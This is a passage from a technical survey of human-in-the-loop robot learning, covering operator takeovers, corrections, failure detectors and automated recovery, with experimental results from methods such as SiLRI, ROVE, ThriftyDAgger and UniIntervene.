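| Push a T-shaped block | Undisturbed | 53% | 27% | 47% | 67% |
| | Disturbed | 27% | 20% | 27% | 47% |
| Hang a knot | Undisturbed | 53% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | Disturbed | 27% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Pick up a spoon | Undisturbed | 87% | 47% | 87% | 87% |
| | Disturbed | 27% | 27% | 60% | 80% |

With 15 trials, a gap of 20 percentage points is only three trials, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. HG-DAgger's drop from 14 successes to one on the bin task is too large to be chance, and it shows that a policy that only imitates can look reliable until something moves. SiLRI's weakness on the disturbed knot task came mainly from the gripper, which it controls by plain imitation and which failed to close over the knot.

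On the bin task, SiLRI performed much worse without RL. Without imitation, the robot learned equally well but took about 13 minutes longer. With a fixed imitation weight of 0.5, it started as fast as the full method, then got worse as more poor corrections came in.

Two operators, one skilled and one unskilled, also taught a robot to push the T-shaped block. When teleoperating the robot, the skilled operator completed the task in 99 steps on average and the unskilled operator in 125. Between minutes 50 and 60 of training, SiLRI's success rate averaged around 74% across the two operators and stayed fairly stable. HG-DAgger averaged 63%, and its lower confidence bound dropped to 40%. Two training runs per method are too few to measure the effect of skill, but the difference between the methods is in the direction one would expect if RL can discard poor interventions.

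SiLRI's central assumption is that operators are right when they act consistently. If an operator makes the same mistake every time, their actions vary little (σ is small), so the policy will copy the mistake closely.

### Clumsy takeovers on a humanoid

An operator can take over a robot arm almost instantly with a 3D mouse, but a humanoid with jointed hands is much harder to take over because the operator's whole body has to match the robot's posture. In *ROVE* (June 2026), a study with a humanoid from XPENG Robotics, one person supervises and pauses the robot when failure looks likely. A second person, in a motion-capture suit and a VR headset, copies the robot's current pose as closely as possible. The supervisor then switches control to the second person, and a filter smooths out the remaining mismatch between the two poses.

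Even skilled operators begin such a takeover badly. They have little or no sense of touch, and they hesitate, pull the hand back or keep struggling in the position that caused the trouble. *ROVE* therefore divides each rescued episode into three parts: the robot's own attempt, an *adaptation* stage in which the operator gets used to the robot's posture, and the recovery.

The reward is −1 for each ordinary step and 0 on success. If the robot fails alone, it receives −500. If an operator rescues it, it receives the same −500 at the end of the adaptation stage. If adaptation takes 20 steps and recovery takes 100, the recovery starts with a value of about −100 and the adaptation with about −620, so the critic learns to treat the fumbling during adaptation as part of the failure. If the penalty came at the moment of takeover, the adaptation would start at about −120, almost as high as the recovery.

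*ROVE* also makes the critic optimistic, so that its estimates favour the better recoveries people have shown. An ordinary critic learns the average outcome from each state, which is too low when the data mix good recoveries with bad ones. *ROVE* gives a weight of 0.7 to outcomes better than the current estimate and 0.3 to worse ones. If half the outcomes from a state are −100 and half are −600, the average is −350 but the optimistic estimate is −250.

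This critic scores states without using actions, so it can also learn from videos of people, which contain no robot commands. For each task, the researchers filmed 180 human attempts from a first-person view, half of them failures. They then use the critic to score each 16-step stretch of robot data by how much the robot's prospects improved, and label the top 30% as good. They train a VLA model on all the stretches and their labels. When the robot works alone, the software steers the model's output towards actions typical of the good label and away from those typical of the other label.

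The robot learned to erase marks from a whiteboard and to put bread into a toaster, starting from about 220 demonstrations of each task. It then practised for three rounds of roughly 70 to 100 new episodes each. Success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard (9 to 16 of 20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster (17 to 26 of 30). Of the four methods that learned from this kind of experience, ROVE had the highest average success. HG-DAgger, which imitated every correction, made the robot hesitant and performed worse than the policy trained on demonstrations alone.

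That last result is the clearest evidence against treating corrections as expert demonstrations. The evidence for the timing of the penalty is weaker. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover gave 50% success on the whiteboard, compared with 80% for the standard method, but that version also lengthened the critic's horizon from 16 steps to 50. With the longer horizon alone, success was 65%, so the timing accounts for 15 points, or three trials out of 20.

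The operator controlled the robot for 25.5% of the time in the whiteboard episodes and 4.5% in the toaster episodes. The toaster figure is low partly because the operator usually let the robot miss the slot three to five times before stopping it. These long unaided attempts reduce the operator's share of the time but don't make any intervention easier.

### Preferences, bonuses and predicted takeovers

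SiLRI and ROVE sort good corrections from bad ones before the policy copies them. Three other methods from 2026 use the operator's help more loosely.

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a takeover as a preference for the operator's action over the policy's. Whenever the operator overrides the policy, the computer stores both actions. Training moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the one it had proposed. This push weakens in a given state as the critic comes to value the policy's current action as highly as the operator's, and it fades in states where nobody intervened.

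On an easy bell-pressing task, OHP-RL succeeded in 100% of trials and HIL-SERL in 98%. On two harder tasks, OHP-RL succeeded in 70% of trials at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag, compared with 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL. SiLRI reached 66% on the sandbag task. Mo and colleagues then had the operator correct the robot only by moving the arm away from danger, without bringing it nearer the goal. Even if these corrections were consistent, imitating them would not move the sandbag. SiLRI's success fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%.

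Q-OIL, from Teegavarapu and colleagues, gives the robot a small bonus for each step under the operator's control. RLIF penalises interventions, but the two are compatible because Q-OIL's bonus is for the operator's correction, while RLIF's penalty is meant for the behaviour that made it necessary. The difficulty is keeping the bonus from spreading back to that behaviour. With a bonus of 0.1 per step, a 30-step rescue would be worth about 2 in bonuses alone, twice the reward for success, and the robot would learn to make mistakes so that the operator would take over.

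Q-OIL prevents this by using two critics. One learns only from the task reward and supplies the value of every future state. The other adds the bonus for the current step and guides the policy. The bonus therefore raises the value of the operator's action but not of the action before it. As takeovers become rarer, so do bonuses, and the robot goes back to pursuing only the task reward. This is consistent with Teegavarapu and colleagues' other finding that the finished policy often solved the task differently from the operator, for example by grasping an object from the other side.

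On three real tasks, Q-OIL raised success by 10 to 50% over other methods with almost 30% less human effort, though one person supervised all the training. It also improved a pretrained VLA model that controlled two arms. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, while a method that combined imitation and RL without a bonus never completed the task.

WHIRL, the method in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trains a network to estimate the probability that the operator will take over at the next time step, and discourages the policy from actions that make a takeover likely. Operators usually step in before an object falls, so the prediction gives an earlier signal than the failure itself would. WHIRL keeps the prediction out of the reward and the critic because operators may step in for different reasons, such as caution or habit, and a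 penalty in the reward would let those differences affect every value estimate.

On five tasks with a 16-jointed robot hand, WHIRL's success rate was 15 to 30 percentage points higher than that of a similar method without the predictive model. It grasped a Lego piece in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 23 for the other method. By the end of training on a drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of recent steps instead of 11.3%. However, each method had only one training run per task, and the same operator supervised every run and knew which method was in use. A more cautious or more relaxed operator might need to retrain the predictive model.

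### When the operator should step in

Researchers give their operators quite different instructions. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* reports that stepping in at every small mistake slows learning and makes the policy dependent on help. Its operators worked to these rules:

- Control the robot completely for the first three to five episodes and finish the task each time.
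- After that, if the robot goes badly off course, let it carry on until the episode times out.
- If it goes wrong twice in the same place, step in earlier in the next episode, where the error begins.
- If it fails five times in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

The first rule calls for the long, successful takeovers that Luo and colleagues warn about, but only for a few episodes. The second rule provides evidence that the policy's own actions lead to failure, which would be missing if the operator constantly rescued the robot. It also uses more robot time, since a failed attempt at the knot task runs for 200 steps, and it is safe only because software limits keep the arm inside a small box. Operators couldn't follow the rules exactly in practice, but the researchers still found them a useful guide.

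WHIRL's operator could take over only when the hand was about to leave the workspace, had dropped the object or was losing its grip on it, and had to release control as soon as the danger passed. The operator could not step in to improve the robot's posture or show it a better motion. These limits make a low intervention rate easier to achieve than under Luo and colleagues' approach, in which the operator also frees a robot that is merely stuck. Intervention rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if their operators followed similar rules.

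## Deciding when to call the human

In human-gated supervision, the operator decides when to intervene and has to keep watching the robot, even when following rules about when to step in. In robot-gated supervision, software estimates whether the robot needs help and alerts the operator, who can do other work in the meantime. However, the software may miss a failure or call the operator when nothing is wrong.

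### A person on watch

In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) chose human gating because they wanted the robot and operator together to complete every job from the start of deployment. They didn't think a robot that judges its own need for help could guarantee that. Their system, Sirius, puts a partly trained robot to work on jobs such as fitting gears onto shafts or packing coffee pods. An operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse whenever the robot is about to go wrong.

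While the robot works, a computer retrains the policy on everything recorded so far. It uses behaviour cloning but gives some steps more weight than others, according to when the operator took over. Each step's weight is the share of training its class should have, divided by the share of the data that class makes up.

Suppose 10% of the recorded steps are demonstrations, 8% are corrections, 4% come just before a takeover, and the remaining 78% are the robot's other steps. Sirius raises corrections to 50% of training, cuts the steps before takeovers to zero and leaves demonstrations at 10%, so the robot's other steps get 40%. Each correction step then has 6.25 times the weight it would have if all steps counted equally, and each of the robot's other steps has about half.

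The discarded stretch before each takeover is 15 steps, or about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. Discarding a stretch instead of a single action fits Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding that people step in after progress has stalled.

After three rounds of work and retraining, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks tested. It beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots, and the operator's share of control fell each round. Liu and colleagues also used takeovers to decide which recordings to keep. When they limited storage to 500 recordings, out of more than 3,000 for one task, and discarded those with the fewest takeovers first, the policy did at least as well and training converged twice as fast. However, each task had only one operator, who still had to watch constantly.

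### ThriftyDAgger

In 2021, Hoque and colleagues published ThriftyDAgger, a method for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations and corrections. The robot decides when to call the human, and does so when it detects novelty or risk.

*Novelty* means that the robot is in a state unlike those in its human data. To measure it, the computer trains five policies on different random samples of that data and compares the actions they propose. If they propose moving the gripper 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 mm to the left, the variance is 0.004 and the state is probably familiar. If they propose 4, −3, 1, 2 and −4 mm, the variance is 9.2. The novelty score is the average variance over all components of the action.

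*Risk* covers states that are familiar but difficult, such as the moment before a ring goes over a peg. It is defined as

risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q is the estimated probability that the policy will reach the goal after action a in state s, slightly discounted for delay. The computer learns Q in much the same way as an RL critic, but uses it only to decide when to call. Q therefore has to separate risky states from safe ones, not rank every possible action.

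The operator chooses a budget, the share of steps at which the robot may call for help, and the computer uses it to set the thresholds. Suppose the budget is 1% and the robot has visited 5,000 states. The computer sets the risk threshold so that only 50 of those states score above it, say at 0.62. It sets the novelty threshold in the same way. The robot then calls for help if its risk is 0.70, but at 0.55 it carries on unless the state is novel.

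The conditions for returning control to the robot are stricter. Risk must fall below the median for the visited states, say 0.20, and the policy's proposed action must be close to the operator's. A robot with a risk of 0.55 therefore keeps control if it already has it but doesn't get it back from the operator. With a single threshold, control could switch back and forth every few steps when risk is near it.

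A budget limits how often the robot calls, regardless of how often it needs help. With a budget of 1%, a poor policy may fail in many states below the threshold, while a nearly perfect one still calls in its riskiest 1% of states.

Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each method started with 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger call the operator when they predict that the robot's action will differ too much from the operator's, and LazyDAgger has a stricter condition for handing control back. The figures for human help are averages over successful training episodes.

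| Method | Takeovers per episode | Human actions per episode | Success alone after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger reached 73% only with both criteria, while HG-DAgger, in which the operator chose when to step in, reached 57%. But ThriftyDAgger's operator controlled 4,153 of the 10,000 training steps, compared with 1,705 for HG-DAgger and 996 for LazyDAgger, so part of its lead may come from the number of corrections rather than their timing. In a second simulated task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger again used more human steps than HG-DAgger but scored 52% to HG-DAgger's 56%.

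ThriftyDAgger needs fewer handovers, but its corrections are longer. By the burden formula, it uses less of the operator's time per successful episode than SafeDAgger if each handover takes more than about 8 steps, but less than LazyDAgger only if each handover takes more than about 52 steps.

A physical surgical robot had to route a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only camera images. After training with ThriftyDAgger, it succeeded without help in 12 of 15 trials, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger and none for behaviour cloning. The two-trial difference between ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger is too small to show which is better. When the robot could still call for help after training, it succeeded in all 15 trials with an average of 1.5 human actions per trial.

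The strongest evidence that robot gating frees the operator comes from a study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots. Between calls, they played Concentration, a game of matching pairs of face-down cards. Each session lasted 350 steps.

| Method | Calls answered | Human actions | Pairs found | Robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
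| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

With ThriftyDAgger, participants found 58% more pairs in the game than with LazyDAgger, the next best robot-gated method, and the robots completed 80% more tasks. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots continuously and didn't play the game. The robots completed only 5.1 tasks, and participants found the work more frustrating and mentally demanding than with ThriftyDAgger. Even with ThriftyDAgger, participants spent about half the session steering robots, so supervising three robots of this quality left one person limited time for anything else.

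### More robots than people

By 2022, companies such as Amazon, Waymo and Zoox had remote staff who helped robots on request. When several robots need help at once, someone or something has to decide which goes first. Fleet-DAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, gives every robot a priority score at each step and sends each free person to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. Each person must stay with that robot for a minimum time, so that they don't have to switch every few steps. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

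Their preferred scoring rule puts stuck robots first, because they can do nothing until a person resets them. Robots in unfamiliar states come next, because correcting them teaches the most, followed by robots at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training, stuck robots wait instead, because a robot with a poor policy will soon need another reset, whereas correcting another robot improves the policy that the whole fleet shares.

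Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots and ten supervisors on three tasks: a humanoid running, a four-legged robot walking and a robot hand turning a cube. Their rule completed more tasks than any alternative, with up to 8.8 times the return on human effort. Its advantage was smaller for the robot hand, which also needed more resets than it did under the other rules. The task may have been too hard for the hand to learn in the time available, in which case quick resets mostly led to more drops.

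The simulated supervisors were trained policies that interpreted each robot's situation perfectly and moved between robots with no delay. In a test with four real arms and two people supervising over the internet, the rule still performed best, but only by a small margin. The arms pushed a cube to a target, and often several pushes were equally good. People chose among them arbitrarily, so the policy was highly uncertain even where it needed no help.

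### States the robot can't undo

In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), a robot learning by RL calls the human only when it can't continue alone, for instance because it has pushed an object off the table. Novelty is a poor reason to call during RL, because exploration means trying unfamiliar things. Calling at every likely failure also has a drawback, since the critic needs some examples of failure to learn which actions cause it.

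PAINT trains a classifier to estimate whether the robot can still get back to a normal starting state. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the robot asks for a reset. The person who resets it also labels the states recorded since the previous reset as reversible or irreversible. This takes few answers because once a state is irreversible, all later states are too. The person labels the middle state, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, so 15 answers are enough for 25,000 states.

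PAINT also teaches the robot to avoid such states. If the lowest normal reward is R, every step in an irreversible state earns R − ε, where ε is a small penalty. Since the robot can't leave, an action that leads there has a value of

(R − ε) / (1 − γ)

With R at 0, ε at 0.1 and the discount factor γ at 0.97, this value is about −3.3. A robot that never succeeds but avoids trouble has a value of 0, so training favors harmless failure.

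In simulation, PAINT needed 80 resets to train a robot to move a mug around a table, and 124, or roughly one every 25,000 steps, to train one to insert a peg. Some earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. If the peg robot ran at ten steps a second, as the memory-card robot did, it would need a person about every 42 minutes. But training ran for about 3 million steps, which would take 83 hours at that speed, and Xie and colleagues did not test PAINT on hardware.

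PAINT can also fail to call the human when it should. If the robot first reaches an irreversible state late in training, the classifier may label it reversible, and the robot then keeps practising uselessly.

### Failure detectors for pretrained policies

VLA models can attempt so many tasks that training a separate detector for each one is impractical. They also need detectors more, because their success rate typically falls from 80–90% on familiar tasks to 30–60% on new ones, according to *SAFE* (2025). Comparing several proposed actions, as ThriftyDAgger does, is slow with such large models. In tests of two VLA models, generating ten proposals took 1.5 and 2.2 times as long as generating one.

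The SAFE detector instead uses a VLA model's internal features from just before the model produces an action. When the model is failing, these features tend to look similar across tasks, whether it has dropped a pot or missed a grasp. A small network trained on successful and failed attempts converts the features into a failure score in under a millisecond. On new tasks in simulation, the better version of SAFE scored a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for chance.

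The model's own confidence in its output is a much weaker signal. On new tasks, the best simple measure of it scored 62% on the same test. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) instead trains a small network to detect when the robot needs help from how that confidence changes over time. The network was most reliable when trained on detailed labels of when the robot needed help, but coarser labels, which take less work, gave competitive results. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals that take little compute, because the one that detects failures early is less accurate than the other.

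In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a detector into a system that several robots share. The detector compares what a robot has done so far in an attempt with every demonstration, and warns if even the closest one is too different. The robot then joins a queue, and the next free operator takes over. If the robot has tipped over a cup of marbles, for example, it first retraces its movements to a point before the spill while a person puts the marbles back.

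On four real tasks, including folding a towel and hanging a mug, the detector averaged nearly 95% accuracy, giving equal weight to catching failures and leaving successes alone. It did over 20% better than earlier detectors. But each round of training needed 30 attempts just to set the detector's threshold, because the policy had changed since the last round.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids this recalibration by monitoring progress on the task instead of the policy. It uses Robometer, the vision-language judge from the *CriticHack* experiments, to estimate progress from camera images. The robot calls for help if the estimate falls sharply over 75 steps, as when an object slips from the gripper, or fails to rise over 225 steps, as when the gripper keeps missing. The settings were the same for all eight tasks tested, four in simulation and four on a real arm.

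A VLA model on the real arm initially succeeded in 39 of 80 trials. After two rounds of corrections, it succeeded in 51 with Reward-DAgger, 44 with Diff-DAgger and 42 with ThriftyDAgger. Diff-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger, which rely on different measures of the policy's uncertainty, often called the human during attempts that were going well. Each round allowed a fixed number of human actions, so these false alarms probably used up some of them on situations the robot could already handle.

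The same settings wouldn't suit every task. The longer window needs 225 steps to fill, so it could never detect a stall in the memory-card task, where episodes last at most 100 steps. Robometer also has trouble telling the wrong drawer from the right one, which could prevent an alarm when a robot makes steady progress on the wrong object. This weakness matters less here than when Robometer supplies the reward, because the policy isn't trained to raise Robometer's score.

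### False alarms and missed failures

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) shows a simulated drive in which an uncertainty measure failed to trigger a request for help before a safety violation, then triggered one while the car was driving correctly. Lowering the uncertainty threshold would catch more failures but cause more false alarms.

SAFE sets its threshold to limit false alarms. If the user chooses a limit of 10%, at most 10% of successful attempts should trigger an alarm, provided they resemble those used to set the threshold. SAFE puts no limit on missed failures, which matter more when a failure can injure someone.

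*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a detector that learns only from the part of a failed attempt before the failure, because data recorded after a robot drops a bowl help little in predicting the drop. The user sets the highest acceptable share of false alarms and the lowest acceptable share of failures caught in time, and the software looks for a threshold that meets both with 90% confidence. In 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the target, it found none and reported this, so a user would learn that the detector wasn't good enough before relying on it.

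When the software did find a threshold, both limits held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40–86% of those runs, though that was far better than the 0–21% for two older ways of setting thresholds.

Detecting failures was harder still on real robots. VLA-TuG caught 47.6% of failures in time on familiar tasks but only 25.8% on new ones, averaged over settings with false-alarm rates of up to 40%. SAFE did no better on the new tasks, at 25.1%, and alarms raised at random would catch roughly 20%. An operator who relied on either detector on new tasks would learn of most failures too late to prevent them.

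Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms once the robot rarely fails. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an alarm is real:

P(failure | alarm) = fT / (fT + (1 − f)F)

Suppose an alarm goes off in 80% of failed attempts and 10% of successful ones. If the robot fails half the time, 89% of alarms are real. If training cuts the failure rate to 5%, only 30% are real. In 100 attempts, the operator would then get about four real alarms and nine or ten false ones, and one failure would trigger no alarm.

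The operator can raise the threshold as the robot improves, but more failures will then go unnoticed. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed failure can do. A robot that fumbles a block until the episode times out wastes some practice, but one that keeps pressing on a tilted memory card may break the board, so someone probably has to watch it regardless of what the detector reports.

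### Time to catch up

Sirius's operator took two seconds to react while watching the robot. Someone called away from other work takes longer, but the experiments that favour robot gating mostly omit this delay. ThriftyDAgger's ring simulator paused until the operator pressed a key, and Fleet-DAgger's simulated supervisors needed no time to catch up.

A robot can wait for the operator if it can stop safely, as when an arm is holding a ring, but not if a cup is already slipping from its grip. Reward-DAgger calls only once a failure has begun to show, and Li and colleagues advise against relying on it where failures are dangerous or hard to reverse. VLA-TuG is designed to call earlier. In one demonstration, it predicted that a gripper was about to miss a mushroom, and the robot paused for a correction, then picked the mushroom up.

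Catching up matters less if the operator doesn't have to respond immediately. *VR-DAgger* (2026) saves short segments in which the policy was uncertain, and a person corrects them in virtual reality. This suits a simulator, which can restore the scene at any saved moment, whereas somebody would have to put everything back on a real table.

When the operator does have to respond, the time needed to catch up on the robot's situation can limit how many robots one person can supervise. Suppose a robot works for five minutes between calls, and the operator needs 30 seconds to get to each call and understand the problem, then 6 seconds to correct it. Each robot then needs 36 seconds of attention in every 336, so one person can supervise nine at most. Halving the correction time would raise the limit only to ten, while cutting the catch-up time to 10 seconds would raise it to 19. In practice, these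 limits would be lower because calls sometimes coincide and robots have to wait.

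## Automating corrections and resets

If software makes the correction, the robot doesn't have to wait for a person to come over and work out what went wrong. Several systems published in 2026 do this during an attempt. Others reset the scene between attempts, or arrange the practice so that the scene seldom needs resetting. These systems usually require something before training starts, such as recordings of earlier attempts, a program for the task, or a set of objects that suits unattended practice.

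### Corrections from one demonstration

Liu et al. first identified four situations in which a HIL-SERL operator has to step in. The policy may settle into ever smaller movements around one spot, errors in the critic may keep sending the arm away from its target, ordinary exploration may run into an obstacle, or the arm may get stuck against the object. Their system, AutoSERL, handles all four by comparing the gripper's position with a single demonstration recorded at a safe distance from any obstacles.

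The main mechanism is a *sliding window*, a stretch of the demonstrated path that moves forward by one point at every time step. At each step, the computer does the following:

1. It finds the point in the window that is nearest to the gripper. If that point is within 2 cm, it leaves the robot alone.
2. Otherwise, it measures the angle between the direction of the path and the line from the gripper to the point. An angle above 90° means that the point lies behind the robot, so the computer again does nothing.
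3. If the point lies ahead, the computer moves the gripper to within 5 mm of it.

Because the window keeps moving, a robot that hovers in one place soon falls more than 2 cm behind, and the software pulls it forward.

The second mechanism, *safety recovery*, frees a robot that is stuck. Before training, someone marks a safe position on the demonstration and a later point where the held object is in firm contact with its target. During practice, the computer tracks which point of the demonstration is nearest to the gripper. If that point lies between the two marks and has moved less than 5 mm in 20 steps, the computer moves the gripper back to the safe position and replays the demonstrated movement from there.

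The third mechanism, *intervention termination*, switches the other two off. Once an episode succeeds with fewer than ten interventions, the robot practises alone. When Liu et al. removed this rule from a drawer-opening task, success peaked after about 19,500 steps and then fell, partly because the policy had come to rely on the corrections. A limit of 50 interventions also worked less well than a limit of ten, because the robot met it too early in training.

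The experiments covered two insertion tasks, three hanging tasks and one task in which the robot used a hook to open a drawer. The table shows how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL took to reach 50 successes in 50 trials, and how well SERL performed without corrections in the same time as AutoSERL. SERL and HIL-SERL each started with 20 demonstrations.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL | SERL's success in AutoSERL's time |
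|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min | 40% |
| Insert a power plug | 8 min | 8 min | 0% |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min | 0% |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min | 12% |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min | 0% |
| Open a drawer | 45 min | 45 min | 0% |

These conditions are easy for a method based on one recording, since nothing changed position between episodes. In the insertion tasks, the gripper's rotation was also limited to less than one degree. Simply replaying the demonstration might have completed some of the tasks, but Liu et al. didn't test this. The policy did improve on its recording: after a deliberately imperfect demonstration of 99 steps, it inserted the power plug in 54 steps. AutoSERL also learned better than SERL when the plug's starting position varied by up to 3 cm, although in that case the corrections stayed on throughout training.

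The two correcting mechanisms depend on each other. With the sliding window but no recovery, the robot did worse than with no corrections, because the window led it into awkward positions it couldn't escape.

With AutoSERL, the operator no longer has to steer the robot, but someone still has to judge whether each episode succeeded, which Liu et al. did by hand. A reward classifier could probably do this instead, but training one would require collecting images. Someone also has to mark the two recovery points and choose the distances. On the power plug, distances of 5 mm and 2 cm worked better than smaller or larger ones.

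### Corrections when progress stalls

AutoSERL's rules depend on the gripper's position, whereas UniIntervene, from Deng and colleagues, relies on an estimate of how well the task is going. They argue that most of the operator's work comes from attempts that are safe but make no progress.

UniIntervene needs a *value* V between 0 and 1 for each moment of an attempt. A network learns it from recordings of earlier successes and failures. A step halfway through a successful recording gets the label 0.5, and every step of a failed one gets 0. A low value alone is a poor reason to intervene, since the robot often passes through low-value states while it aligns or regrasps an object. The trigger therefore depends on the recent trend:

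R = (1 − V) Σ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

The sum covers the last eight steps, and ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago. The constant 0.005 is the expected progress per step, which would complete the task in 200 steps. R is about 0.02 if the value has stayed at 0.3 for eight steps, and about −0.02 if it has been rising by 0.01 a step and has just reached 0.3. Another network learns to predict R, and the software takes over when the predicted R is no longer negative.

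To give the software a target state, Deng and colleagues store 120 to 240 situations per task from earlier attempts and pair each with a higher-value state that the robot reached later in the same attempt. The software finds the stored situation most similar to the current one, and a recovery policy then moves the robot towards the paired state. This policy is trained by imitation on the stretches of the earlier attempts between each situation and its paired state.

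Deng and colleagues tested the system on five tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a memory module. Average success rose from 81% with HIL-SERL to 88%, a relative gain of 8.6%. That is seven more successes in 100 trials, which could be chance. The human intervention rate changed more, falling from 34.3% to 14.6%, a relative reduction of 57%. On the memory module, the rate fell from 32.3% to 12.1% while success rose from 85% to 95%.

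Stored goals raised the success rate above what stall detection achieved alone. In tests on two of the tasks, removing them left the detector as accurate as before but lowered success from 95% to 85%.

Part of the human work now happens before the assisted training begins, because the value network and the memory both require recordings of the same task, including failures. Deng and colleagues' intervention rate doesn't include the effort of collecting these recordings. Recovery may also be unreliable when the robot fails in a way the memory doesn't cover, so a person remains on call for rare or unsafe failures.

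### Choosing among kinds of help

UniIntervene's detector and recovery policy stay fixed while the robot improves, so help that suits a beginner may continue after the robot has outgrown it. In UniIntervene++, Deng and colleagues let the computer learn during practice who should be in control. It chooses among three options:

- The RL policy carries on.
- *Trajectory correction* steers the gripper towards a point on a successful demonstration.
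- *CodePolicy* runs a program for the task, made up of movements, gripper commands and pauses, using the estimated positions of the objects.

A scheduler learns the value of each option much as a critic learns the value of actions. Its reward is the task reward minus a small penalty for using either kind of help and for taking a long time. Without further checks, the scheduler might always choose the reliable program and never learn that the policy had become just as reliable. The software therefore regularly runs the policy alone for a while and checks how far it gets along the demonstrated path. These tests get longer when the policy passes repeatedly and shorter when it strays too far or behaves unsafely.

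As the robot learned to transfer a ring, the policy's share of automatic control rose from 36% to 91%, and its success rate when working alone rose from 0% to 88%. Deng and colleagues also ran the earlier systems on the same five tasks, with 60 trials per task.

| System | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
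| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL did much worse here than in Liu et al.'s own experiments, mainly on tasks that involve more than bringing a held object to a target. It needed human control for 0.1% of steps when inserting a tube, but for 33.6% when folding a towel. In one attempt at the ring task, the gripper missed the ring. AutoSERL guided the arm back to the demonstrated path, and the arm finished the motion without the ring. CodePolicy can reopen the gripper and try again after a missed grasp.

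The HIL-SERL baseline varies between experiments. On the whiteboard-wiping task, its human intervention rate was 30.5% in the UniIntervene experiments and 63.1% in these, although the same laboratory ran both on the same model of arm. Percentage reductions against HIL-SERL therefore depend a good deal on how the operator behaved in each experiment.

CodePolicy accounts for most of UniIntervene++'s success. Without it, and without human corrections, the robot never learned the ring or the towel task. When the computer chose among the three options at random, with fixed probabilities, the robot still succeeded 75% of the time on the ring task and 80% on the towel task, compared with 88% and 85% for the learned scheduler. The task program now supplies much of what the operator used to contribute during practice. It has to contain a workable plan before training starts, and it depends on cameras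 that can locate the objects.

### An assistant that gives demonstrations

Automation can also reduce the work of teaching by imitation. In *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a software assistant supplies most of the demonstrations and most of the corrections.

A person first records one demonstration and divides it into stages. In each stage, they mark where the gripper moves freely and where it works close to an object. Existing vision models then find the object in a new scene and calculate how far it has moved and turned since the demonstration. The assistant shifts the recorded path to match. It produces nine more demonstrations this way, and the robot learns a first policy from all ten.

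The assistant and the policy then take turns at random for four rounds of practice, eight actions at a time. The assistant's chance of getting the next turn is 70% in the first round and falls to 24% in the last. The assistant always has control near objects, where mistakes are more likely to ruin the attempt. The person watches and takes over when the assistant or the policy is about to fail. The policy learns only from the assistant's and the person's actions.

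On four tasks, policies trained with Easy-IIL came within four percentage points of those trained with HG-DAgger, Sirius and a similar method. With Easy-IIL, people performed a ninth to a tenth as many of the recorded actions, including those in the initial demonstrations.

Ten people rated their workload on the two simulated tasks, and five of them also rated the two real ones. The table shows average raw NASA-TLX scores out of 100 for Easy-IIL and for the least demanding of the three standard methods.

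| Task | Standard method | Easy-IIL |
|---|---|---|
| Put a basketball in a hoop (simulated) | 56.5 | 25.3 |
| Put a chicken leg in a pan and cover it (simulated) | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Hang up a cup | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker and close it | 81.7 | 38.3 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the difference is significant at p < 0.01. Their two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.06 from five pairs of scores, so the result must draw on more than one score per person for the real tasks. Still, the scores fell by more than half on every task. Hands-on work fell much more, by nine- or tenfold. The scores may have fallen less because people still had to watch every attempt.

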